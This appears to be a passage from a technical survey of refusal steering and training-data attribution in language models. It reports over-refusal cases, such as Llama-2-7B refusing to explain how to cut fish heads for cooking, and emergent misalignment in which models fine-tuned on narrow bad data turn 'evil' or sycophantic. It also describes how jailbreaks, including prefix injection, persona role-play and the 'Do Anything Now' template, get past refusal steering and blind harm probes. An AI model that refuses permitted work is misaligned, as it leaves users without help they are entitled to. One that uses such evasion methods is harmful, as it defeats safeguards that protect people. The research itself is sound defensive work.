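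### Removing only what is specific to false refusal

One proposed repair builds a false-refusal direction and protects correct refusals by subtracting what the two have in common. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, a different group from the one that tested harm probes on swapped prompts, used three sets of requests: harmful ones, ordinary harmless ones, and harmless ones that look harmful. Writing μ for the average activation of each set, they computed

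true refusal: r = μ(harmful) − μ(ordinary)

false refusal: w = μ(looks harmful) − μ(ordinary)

With r̂ for r scaled to length 1, they then subtracted from w the part that lies along r, and projected the remainder out of the model's activations:

w′ = w − λ(w · r̂)r̂

x′ = x − (x · ŵ′)ŵ′

Here ŵ′ is w′ scaled to length 1. When λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to r, so removing it leaves each activation's score along r unchanged. A smaller λ removes more false refusals but is more likely to remove correct ones too. Wang and colleagues call this partial orthogonalization.

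Suppose the first number in an activation measures the refusal signal shared by harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful, and the second measures something specific to false refusals. Then r̂ = (1, 0). If a harmful request lies at (5, 0), a harmless request that looks harmful at (3, 4), and ordinary requests at (0, 0), then w = (3, 4). The table shows how much of the shared signal each request keeps after the repair.

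| λ | Direction removed, before scaling | Harmful request keeps | Harmless request keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 4) | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 4) | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | (3, 4) | 3.2 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the harmful request is unchanged, but the harmless one keeps everything it shares with harmful requests. The model now answers the harmless request only if that shared signal is too weak to cause a refusal on its own.

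In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2-7B with λ = 1 refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, on the grounds that it was unsafe and unhygienic. With λ = 0.8, it agreed to help but warned that removing the heads could harm the fish's health. With λ = 0.6, it gave ordinary instructions.

The next table shows how often the same model complied after each intervention. OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult subset of OR-Bench, also supplied the examples used to build w.

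| Direction removed from Llama-2-7B | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| True refusal, r | 93.0% | 100% |
| False refusal, w | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal after subtraction, w′ | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Removing w without the subtraction made the model comply with nearly half of the harmful requests, so the two refusal directions overlapped enough in this model to affect its behavior. The subtraction restored almost all of the correct refusals and kept much of the benefit. Another results table in the paper gives 5.4% instead of 3.1% for the repaired model, which doesn't change the conclusion.

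The repair worked less well on other tests and models. On OKTest, another set of harmless requests, compliance rose only from 59% to 65%. In Llama-2-70B, compliance with OR-Bench-Hard rose from 4.7% to 30.5%, but the model still refused most of those requests. Lowering λ also quickly raised compliance with harmful requests in three of the four models tested, though it stayed low in Llama-2-13B.

Form enters this method through the choice of direction. Wang and colleagues picked the layer and token whose direction most reduced this score:

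log P(answer starts with a refusal word) − log P(answer starts with any other word)

The score is above zero when refusal words have more than half of the probability. These words include "Sorry" but also "I", which can begin either a refusal or a helpful answer. The half-helpful answer about fish, for example, began "I'm happy to help". The compliance rates on harmless requests also came from phrase matching, so they don't show that the answers were useful.

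### Where the repair fails

A repair can preserve refusals of plainly worded harmful requests and still weaken refusals of the same requests when they are disguised. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested for this by dividing specificity, the absence of side effects from steering, into three kinds. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and its scores on unrelated tasks. Control specificity means it still refuses ordinary harmful requests. Robust specificity means it still refuses them when an attacker adds a jailbreak.

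They applied partial orthogonalization and four other steering methods to four models. For the jailbreak test, they put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 attacks. The table shows the results before and after steering with partial orthogonalization. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score that the classifier Llama Guard 2 gave the answers.

| Model | Complied with hard OR-Bench requests | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, same requests with jailbreaks |
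|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

The repair made every model less safe under jailbreaks, although it looks excellent by the first two measures and barely changed general abilities. The other four methods had the same problem, even though their training used examples of correct refusals. Safety under jailbreaks fell by between 5 and 30 percentage points across all 20 combinations of method and model.

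Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on Qwen's activations. In a plot of the two directions along which the activations varied most, harmful requests with jailbreaks lay close to harmless ones. A method that makes the model more compliant in that region will also make it more compliant with these jailbreaks. The plot omits variation along other directions, so it supports this explanation without proving it.

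Partial orthogonalization also protects only the signal along r, which comes from plain harmful requests. In the worked example, a jailbroken request at (2, 3) has lost much of that signal, and the model may refuse it only because of the second number. The repair removes that number and leaves (2, 0), so the model may no longer refuse. Nothing in the calculation protects the refusal of a harmful request whose new form has moved it away from the requests used to build r.

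Goyal and Daumé's test also applied the repair differently, steering at one chosen layer and token position, while Wang and colleagues' original method projected out their direction at every layer and token. The loss of safety could therefore differ for the original method.

### Letting a probe decide when to steer

Gated steering makes the effect depend more directly on the request. A probe estimates whether the request is harmful, and the system adds a refusal direction only if the estimate passes a threshold. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested this on several kinds of model. Most of their experiments used Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, the mechanism most language models use to look back at earlier tokens.

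Their system checks each prompt once. If h is the activation, b an offset and σ a function that turns any number into a probability, the rule is

if σ(w · h + b) > θ, use y + αu; otherwise, use y

Here y is the output of a chosen layer while the model writes its answer, w is the probe's direction, and u is the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. The probe's direction detected harm well, but amplifying it did not control refusal, so the researchers needed a separate direction to steer the model.

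The next table shows the gate's effect. The attack was prefix injection, a jailbreak that gets the model to open with a compliant phrase, and the harmless requests sounded harmful.

| System | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| Steering every request | 5.0% | 86.0% |
| Steering only when the probe fires | 5.0% | 12.0% |

The gate kept the full protection, and over-refusal stayed at the original 12%. It could not fall below that because the gate can only add refusals. The harmless requests were of the kind used to train the probe, so the figures in the last column are optimistic.

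The probe wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which it had not been trained on. The steered model refused 94% of those flagged requests, and total over-refusal rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. Steering added almost nothing to the probe's decision. Bosco and Srinivasan compared it with a much simpler system that returns a fixed refusal message whenever the same probe fires, and that system refused 47.5% of the harmless requests and stopped the attacks equally well.

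So gating solves the problem of pushing every request equally, but it moves the task of separating form from substance into the probe. The probe can fail in both directions:

- A probe trained only on plain prompts flagged every harmless prompt that the researchers put into a jailbreak template, in both transformer models and at both sites they tested in a hybrid model. Adding harmless prompts in templates to the training data fixed this everywhere except at one of the hybrid's sites.
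- In the recurrent model RWKV-6, wrapping harmful requests in a well-known role-play template called "Do Anything Now" lowered the probe's detection rate from 100% to 0%. The gate then never opened, and the model ran without protection.

Steering strength still matters after the gate opens. When the researchers steered too strongly, the text became repetitive and incoherent. A phrase matcher no longer classified it as refusal, so measured over-refusal fell even though the model had not become more helpful. Any plot of refusal against steering strength should therefore include a check that the answers are still coherent.

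### Persona and written reasoning

A single refusal direction was less effective against role-play. Against a jailbreak that gave Falcon-Mamba a persona, gated steering lowered the jailbreak's success rate only from 81.5% to 30.0%. Of 200 steered answers, 169 began with a disclaimer, compared with 13 before steering. At least 28 of them then went on to give the forbidden help, so steering restored only the form of a refusal in those answers.

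Bosco and Srinivasan found a separate persona direction by measuring what the role-play template added to the activations of harmful requests. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.30. In a version that suppressed the persona at a single layer, they compared the two interventions:

| Intervention | Successful role-play attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Add refusal | 38.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% |
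| Do both | 17.5% |

The combination helped less on Mistral-7B and failed on RWKV-6 and the hybrid model. On Mistral, adding the refusal direction alone even raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

Written reasoning can also cause over-refusal, as it did when Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS-20B a ready-made argument that a harmless request was harmful. A gate that checks only the prompt runs before this reasoning, so it would return the same result with or without the argument and could not detect or correct the over-refusal.

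## Influence and gradient scores: shared wording or shared cause

Probes and steering show how a trained model handles a request, but not which training examples caused that behavior. Influence functions estimate how the behavior would change if an example's weight in training changed slightly. Researchers usually measure the behavior as the probability the model gives a particular text, so an example can score highly because it shares the text's subject or phrasing, even if it taught the model nothing harmful.

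### Deriving the influence function

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard derivation. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, which is high when the model gives that example's text a low probability. Training looks for the θ that minimizes J(θ), the average loss over all N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

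J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The gradient, ∇, lists the slope with respect to each parameter. The derivation has four steps:

1. At the new minimum θ(ε), every slope is zero: ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to 0: H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves.
3. Solve for the movement of the parameters: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
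4. Choose a number f(θ) that measures the behavior and apply the chain rule:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, the gradient of the training example, is the example's push on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a parameter change, which is small in directions where the loss curves steeply. The gradient of the behavior converts the parameter change into a change in f. A positive score means extra weight on z would increase f. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/N.

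If a model has a single parameter, the slope of f is 3, the curvature is 2 and the slope of the example's loss is −4, then I(z) = −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6. With 1,000 training examples, removing z should lower f by about 0.006. If the curvature were 20 instead of 2, the effect would be a tenth as large.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the change in a training example's weight is tiny. Neither assumption quite holds for a large language model, whose training usually stops before a minimum. The Hessian is also far too large to invert, since it has one entry for every pair of parameters. Researchers therefore often use an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's curvature using two much smaller matrices.

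### Gradient dot products and cosines

A cheaper score leaves out the Hessian. If f is the log-probability of a target answer, its gradient is the negative of the gradient of the answer's loss, and the formula reduces to

dot product: ∇L(target) · ∇L(z)

One small training step on z lowers the target's loss by roughly the learning rate times the dot product, so the score is high when training on z makes the target answer more likely.

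Dividing the dot product of two gradients by both their lengths gives their cosine, which stops an example from scoring highly just because its gradient is large. LESS, a popular method, uses the cosine but also adjusts the training gradient for how the optimizer scales its steps.

### Why wording affects the score

A model's loss on an answer is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens, so the gradient is also a sum over tokens. The dot product of two answers' gradients therefore compares every token in one answer with every token in the other and adds up the similarities. If only a few tokens carry the dangerous content, most of these pairs don't involve it.

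The subject of the prompt also affects the score. For one weight matrix in the network, a token's gradient is δaᵀ, where a is the input to that layer and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The dot product of two such gradients is

(a · a′) × (δ · δ′)

The input a depends on all the text so far, including the prompt, so two answers to similar prompts can have similar values of a throughout. This magnifies any similarity in δ.

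*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that unsafe tokens have much larger gradients than other tokens, but that harmless tokens can still outweigh them in a long answer.

A toy example shows how a refusal can score almost as high as a dangerous answer. Suppose the target is a dangerous answer of 13 tokens. Eight tokens name the subject, and each contributes (1, 0, 0) to the gradient. Four are filler such as "the", and each contributes (0, 1, 0). The last gives the dangerous detail and contributes (0, 0, 1). The whole gradient is (8, 4, 1), which has length 9.

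A refusal to the same question may repeat most of its words. Suppose it has the same eight subject tokens and four filler tokens, but its last token expresses the refusal. That token makes the dangerous detail less likely and contributes (0, 0, −1). For simplicity, the answers on other subjects in the table contain no subject tokens.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with target | Cosine with target |
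|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer to the same question | (8, 4, 1) | 81 | 1.00 |
| Refusal of the same question | (8, 4, −1) | 79 | 0.98 |
| Dangerous answer on another subject | (0, 4, 1) | 17 | 0.46 |
| Harmless answer on another subject | (0, 4, 0) | 16 | 0.44 |
| Long harmless answer on another subject | (0, 24, 0) | 96 | 0.44 |

The refusal scores 79, close to the dangerous answer's 81 and far above a dangerous answer on another subject. The long harmless answer has the highest dot product because it contains so much filler. The cosine corrects for its length but does little to separate the refusal from the dangerous answer.

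The refusal's score is calculated correctly, because training on the refusal would make most of the target's words more likely, and f counts all those words equally. But the score measures an effect on the text's likelihood, and it's a mistake to read it as a measure of harm. Real gradients might separate the two answers better, because a refusal and a dangerous answer usually begin with different words, and making one opening more likely makes the other less likely.

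### Word overlap and the sources of facts

The first evidence that shared wording could compete with attribution methods came from tracing facts. In 2022, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could find the training passages that state a fact the model has learned. The methods did worse than BM25, a standard search formula that doesn't use the language model and ranks passages by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight.

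A 2023 study from Anthropic, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters and examined how the most influential training passages resembled the model's output. In smaller models, these passages often shared strings of words with the output, while in larger models they more often shared a theme, sometimes across languages. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases, so wording still mattered in large models.

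Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) returned to fact tracing in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They reran the 2022 test, then built a version in which word overlap would help less. For 20 common answers, they changed half of the training examples to a consistent wrong answer, such as Canada instead of Italy. After training, a model might state that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The task was to find the other examples with the same replacement, such as one giving Canada as the country where a cheese originated, which share little with the query besides the false answer.

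The table shows what share of the correct training examples each method placed in its top 50 for Llama-3.2-1B. "Activation similarity", another simple baseline, is the cosine between activations at the last token.

| Method | Original facts | Replaced answers |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.8% | 23.6% |
| Activation similarity | 45.0% | 55.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 4.9% | 46.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.9% | 58.4% |
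| LESS | 16.5% | 57.3% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 8.7% | 48.5% |

BM25 ranked first on the original test and last on the new one. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the original test has ten correct examples per fact and the new one has about 60 per answer, too many to fit in the top 50. Some word overlap also remained in the new test. BM25 could still match the false answer itself, and its first correct result tended to come near the top of its ranking. The activation baseline did nearly as well as the best gradient method, so finding these examples doesn't require gradients.

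To test cause directly, Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples for the original facts, retrained the models and measured how often they still gave the right answer. Llama-3.2-1B was right 30.4% of the time without the examples LESS chose, compared with 35.7% without those BM25 chose. Removing LESS's examples also reduced accuracy more in the other two models, even though LESS had found only 16.5% of the passages that state the facts. So a passage that states a fact in the same words is not necessarily the one the model's answer depends on.

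### Refusals as distractors

DATE-LM's other test is closer to the problem of tracing harm. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, trained a model on the mixture, and used each attribution method to look for the unsafe ones. The targets were 10 to 30 held-out unsafe prompts with their unsafe answers. They ran the test separately with unsafe data from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench.

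They then made the test harder by adding between 66 and 121 refusals of toxic prompts to the ordinary data. Developers include such examples to make models safer, so a filter should leave them in. One refusal responds to a request for advice on treating women as the Taliban did. It repeats most of the question, much like the refusal in the toy example.

The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Each unsafe example has a share of unsafe examples among those ranked at or above it, and AUPRC is roughly the average of these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores less than 0.01 here because unsafe examples are rare. The next table gives average scores over the three sources, first without the refusals and then with them. The researchers could not run two of the methods on the largest model because they needed too much compute.

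| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.672 → 0.498 | 0.759 → 0.597 | 0.989 → 0.585 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.522 → 0.326 | 0.550 → 0.302 | 0.371 → 0.234 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.584 → 0.466 | 0.686 → 0.510 | 0.567 → 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 → 0.515 | 0.695 → 0.481 | 0.627 → 0.372 |
| DataInf (approximate influence) | 0.563 → 0.328 | 0.552 → 0.304 | – |
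| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 0.571 → 0.313 | 0.609 → 0.334 | – |

Every average fell. The second table shows detectors that judge the text without using the trained model.

| Detector | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| GradSafe | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| AEGIS | 0.332 | 0.314 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.269 | 0.253 |

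Most of these detectors' scores barely changed. GradSafe's identical scores are surprising because it uses the gradient of a compliant reply to the prompt, so it should flag toxic prompts even when the model refused them.

The scores behind these averages differ widely between sources. On JailbreakBench, before the refusals were added, the five gradient methods found the unsafe examples almost perfectly in both smaller models, scoring at least 0.999. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the highly structured data made this easy. Adding the refusals lowered the scores to between 0.369 and 0.596.

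The JailbreakBench test had 70 unsafe examples and 100 refusals. A method that ranked all 170 above the ordinary conversations, but in random order, would score about 70/170, or 0.41. The dot product, DataInf and EK-FAC all scored slightly below this in both smaller models, while the cosine and LESS scored above it. So the first three methods may have detected toxic prompts without distinguishing dangerous answers from refusals.

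On XSTest-response, the same calculation gives 66/187, or 0.35, but some methods did much better. The cosine fell only from 0.798 to 0.772 in Llama-3.2-1B, and LESS rose from 0.724 to 0.734 in Pythia. Adding harmless examples to a fixed ranking can't raise its AUPRC, so the scores of the original examples must have changed, presumably because the researchers retrained the model with the refusals included. Gradient scores can therefore distinguish harmful answers from refusals, but how well depends heavily on the dataset.

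Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are highly sensitive to similarities in style. But apart from any similarity in style, the refusals answer the same kind of prompt as the unsafe examples, often on the same subject. To isolate layout, a test would need harmless answers that share the unsafe examples' layout but cover unrelated subjects. The researchers also planted the unsafe examples. As the interpretability company Goodfire notes in *probe based data attribution*, existing benchmarks of this kind rely on deliberately poisoned data, so their results may not carry over to harmful behavior that emerges on its own.

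### Detecting unsafe examples and finding causes

A classifier that recognizes unsafe text can detect planted examples without showing that they caused the model's behavior. Jiao and colleagues therefore removed the top 30 examples chosen by each of four methods, including LESS, retrained the models, and had GPT-4o judge their answers. Removing LESS's choices gave the lowest rate of fully harmful answers in all nine combinations of model and dataset, although WildGuard had been better at detecting unsafe examples on average. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxicChat, the rate was 40.7% with all the unsafe data, 27.3% after WildGuard's removals and 22.7% after LESS's.

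This is some evidence that gradient scores contain causal information that a text classifier lacks. But the comparison had no baseline that removed 30 random examples, and some of the results look noisy. For Pythia on JailbreakBench, the rate was 42.0% after removing the examples LESS selected, higher than the 38.7% with nothing removed.

The researchers ran this experiment only without the refusals. If the refusals were included, a method that ranks them highly would delete safety training data along with the harmful examples, which could make the model less safe. Retraining in that setting would show how much damage results from confusing refusals with harmful examples.

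### Choosing a cleaner target

One fix is to change the target text. Pan and colleagues searched for 97 unsafe ToxicChat examples in a training set of about 41,800 (0.23%), and ran a similar test with 65 from XSTest-response. In both tests, the training set also included more than 100 safe responses to unsafe prompts. They found that the model's own harmful answers made poor targets because so much of each answer was harmless text.

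The DABUF method first uses Llama Guard 3 to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples. People check these, and the confirmed ones become the targets. DABUF then ranks the whole training set by gradient cosine with the targets. In the jailbreak tests, this improved AUPRC by up to 7.5% over existing detectors. For gender bias, where the model's answers were short, the researchers used those answers directly and report an improvement of up to 44.1%.

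Jiao and colleagues measured how much the choice of target matters. The table shows LESS's AUPRC on Pythia-1B, without refusals in the training data.

| Source of unsafe data | Target: answers from the dataset | Target: the model's own unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.388 | 0.097 |
| XSTest-response | 0.724 | 0.006 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.000 | 0.002 |

A random ranking would score about 0.007 for the last two sources, so the model's own answers were useless as targets. This is a serious problem for anyone investigating a real failure, because they start with a bad answer from the model rather than a set of confirmed training examples.

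Harmless text may not be the only reason. The average gradient of the log-probability over everything a model might write, weighted by how likely each output is, is exactly zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Gradients from a model's own answers therefore tend to cancel out. The researchers kept only answers with the highest harm rating, so the cancellation would be incomplete, but it could still weaken the signal.

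Verified examples reduce the noise, but if they all come from one jailbreak collection, their shared template becomes part of the target. A later version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, addresses the noise more directly by trying to remove the contribution of neutral tokens.

### Scoring tokens instead of documents

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tested ordinary influence functions on toxicity. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, scored every training example by its influence on a set of toxic passages, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text.

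The researchers noticed that the most influential documents often contained many common tokens, such as punctuation and "the". A long document can also hold a single toxic sentence, which one score for the whole document would hide. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, they could split the influence score in the same way, after subtracting the gradient of non-toxic text from the target:

score of token j = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token j)

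Splitting the score would not be enough by itself. In the toy example, the dot product with the target is 8 for a subject token, 4 for a filler token and only 1 for the dangerous token.

The IF-Guide method treats tokens with the top 1% of scores as candidates. It favors documents with many high-scoring tokens, includes one token on either side of each candidate, and stops once it has selected 2% of the training data. Training then penalizes the model for giving those tokens a high probability.

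The table shows results for Pythia-1B. Each toxicity figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was classified as toxic. The first figure comes from Detoxify, a classifier that mostly detects explicit abuse, and the second from a classifier trained to detect implied insults and stereotypes.

| Training | Explicit toxicity | Implicit toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
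| Ordinary | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.74 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.48 |
| Remove documents that Detoxify flags | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.58 |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.22 |

The penalty accounts for part of this improvement. When Coalson and colleagues ignored the selected tokens during training of Pythia-410M, explicit toxicity was about 26%, compared with 33.4% after removing documents that Detoxify flagged. Adding the penalty lowered it to about 9%. So selecting tokens by score worked better than filtering documents with the classifier, but by a smaller margin than the main results suggest. The method was also sensitive to the number of neighboring tokens included. With none, or with two on each side instead of one, explicit toxicity was about 43% to 45%.

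Detoxify also helped choose the toxic passages used as targets. IF-Guide cut toxicity about ninefold as measured by Detoxify, but only about 2.4-fold as measured by the other classifier. Either IF-Guide removes explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse, or some of its gain comes from fitting how Detoxify scores particular words. Human ratings of the remaining text could help distinguish these explanations.

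### Comparing high-scoring examples with random ones

If influence scores identify causes, changing the highest-scoring examples should have more effect than changing the same number of random ones. Luo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found little advantage in removing influential examples or giving them more weight. In DATE-LM's test of choosing data for fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B models trained on examples chosen by gradient cosine did worse than those trained on random examples, scoring 58.4 versus 60.2 on a general knowledge test and 57.8 versus 59.6 on arithmetic.

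Luo and colleagues tried a different intervention, keeping each selected prompt but rewriting its response. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used an EK-FAC influence function to rank the fine-tuning data by predicted effect on abstention, then selected the top 2.5% and, separately, the bottom 2.5%. They retrained four models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses with statements that the question couldn't be answered.

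Deleting or reweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting them worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions.

| Model | Original data | Rewrite random examples | Rewrite top-ranked examples | Rewrite bottom-ranked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
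| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The random examples received the same kind of replacement response, so stock wording alone can't explain the difference. It mattered which prompts received those responses. The gains were also largest for the two kinds of unanswerable question the researchers had used as targets.

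Examples at both ends of the ranking were good targets for rewriting, although the formula predicts opposite effects for their original responses. One of the top-ranked examples declines to give a social security number for Alice from *Alice in Wonderland*, and one from the bottom confidently compares two pieces of music that the user is unsure about. The size of a score therefore seems to indicate which prompts are relevant to abstention, but its sign is much less reliable. For harm, the sign matters because it should separate a dangerous answer from a refusal of the same question.

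In OLMo2-1B, most other ways of choosing examples, including the gradient dot product and cosine, did little better than random selection. The Hessian seems to have helped here, whereas in DATE-LM the cosine usually beat EK-FAC. The OLMo2-1B comparison had no word-overlap baseline such as BM25, so we don't know whether searching for prompts that resemble the target questions would have found equally useful examples.

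The researchers repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo2-7B and scored every test so that higher is better. The harmful requests in the table come from WildJailbreak and HarmBench, and XSTest again measures over-refusal.

| Change to the training data | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite random responses as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
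| Rewrite top-ranked responses as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Double the weight of top-ranked examples | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Double the weight of bottom-ranked examples | 0.784 | 0.863 | 0.544 |

Doubling the weight of examples predicted to increase refusal lowered the HarmBench safety score, and doubling the weight of those predicted to reduce refusal raised it. Rewriting the top-ranked responses made the model safer but halved its XSTest score, which the researchers interpret as a substantial risk of over-refusal. Rewriting randomly chosen responses hardly changed the XSTest score, so the drop came from the choice of prompts. On a second set of harmless requests, the score improved from 0.644 to 0.764, so it is uncertain how much the rewriting harmed the model's handling of harmless requests. Luo and colleagues suggest that their target set was too broad because it averaged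 many kinds of safety refusal into a single gradient.

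## Tracing behavior to training data through activation directions

Some researchers have replaced the target text with a direction in activation space so that influence scores depend less on the wording of one answer. The score then estimates how far a training example moves the model along a direction for a trait such as malice or harmful compliance, so the ranking of examples depends on what that direction represents.

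### Replacing the target text with a direction

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from the standard influence function and change only the behavior it measures. Let a(x) be the activation at a chosen layer on a test input x, and let v be the direction for the concept. In place of the log-probability of an answer, they use

f(θ) = v · a(x)

so the score of a training example z becomes

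I(z) = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive score means that more weight on z would raise the concept's activation on x. The wording of the test input x still has some effect on the score, because the first gradient depends on x. For x, the researchers used the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge rated highest for the trait.

This score takes as much computation as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper ones by simplifying it in steps:

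1. Ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score becomes −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ ∇L(z, θ).
2. Apply the chain rule. Let D_x hold the slopes of the test activation with respect to the parameters, and D_z the same slopes for the training example. Let g be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its own activation. The score is then −vᵀ(D_x D_zᵀ)g.
3. Replace the matrix D_x D_zᵀ with the identity. This leaves −v · g, and the test input drops out.
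4. Replace the gradient with a difference. The vector −g points the way the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. For a prompt p with training answer y, approximate this by a(p, y) − a(p, y′), where y′ is the answer the model currently gives.

The result is called the projection difference:

v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

Chen, Arditi and colleagues had already proposed this score in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which finds directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Leaving out the model's current answer gives an even simpler score, the vector filter:

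v · a(p, y)

The third step is the hardest to justify, because it assumes that a change to one example's activation carries over unchanged to every other input. Dropping y′ can also cause examples to be ranked wrongly. Suppose a training answer scores 5 along v, and the model's current answer to the same prompt also scores 5. The projection difference is 0, so training on that example should change little. A second training answer scores 3 where the model's current answer scores −1, for a difference of 4. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although training on the second should change the model more.

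The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | What it needs for each training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Activations | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | Activations and a new answer from the model | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Gradients | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | Gradients | 1,161 seconds |

These times leave out the work of estimating the inverse Hessian, which only the last two methods need, so the real gap is wider.

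### Filtering and retraining

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to grade-school math problems. Half of each dataset was good answers. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 100 for a trait labeled "evil" and, separately, for sycophancy.

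The researchers ranked the training examples with each method, then retrained the model without the highest-scoring examples and, separately, on those examples alone. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the evil score was about 10% after training on the selected examples, compared with about 1% after training on everything. For sycophancy, projection difference, which takes much less compute, did best on the opinions and medical datasets.

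The scores that need little compute beat the ordinary influence function when the bad training answers resembled the behavior under test, as the opinions and medical advice did. On the math dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Projection difference did better there but was less reliable than the gradient methods. This is probably because a wrong sum doesn't sound malicious. The vector filter measures only how strongly a text activates the direction, so it misses examples that make the model malicious without sounding malicious. A gradient method estimates the effect of training on an example, so it can still find such examples.

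Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OASST1, a set of conversations that people wrote to train open assistants, 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning the base model Qwen2-7B on all the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. They then trained only on the examples that each method ranked safest. The vector filter did best. Training on 5% of the data produced the same instruction-following score as training on all of it, with an evil score of 0.8.

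The change in evil score is small on a scale of 100, and training on less data also exposes a model to fewer toxic examples. Comparing the result with that for a random 5% of the data would show how much of the improvement came from the ranking.

### Does the score follow wording or meaning?

Kowal and colleagues argue that Concept Influence matches training examples by meaning, whereas ordinary influence functions match them by wording. Their main evidence is one answer from a Qwen model trained on extreme opinions. Asked about revenge, the model recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech law.

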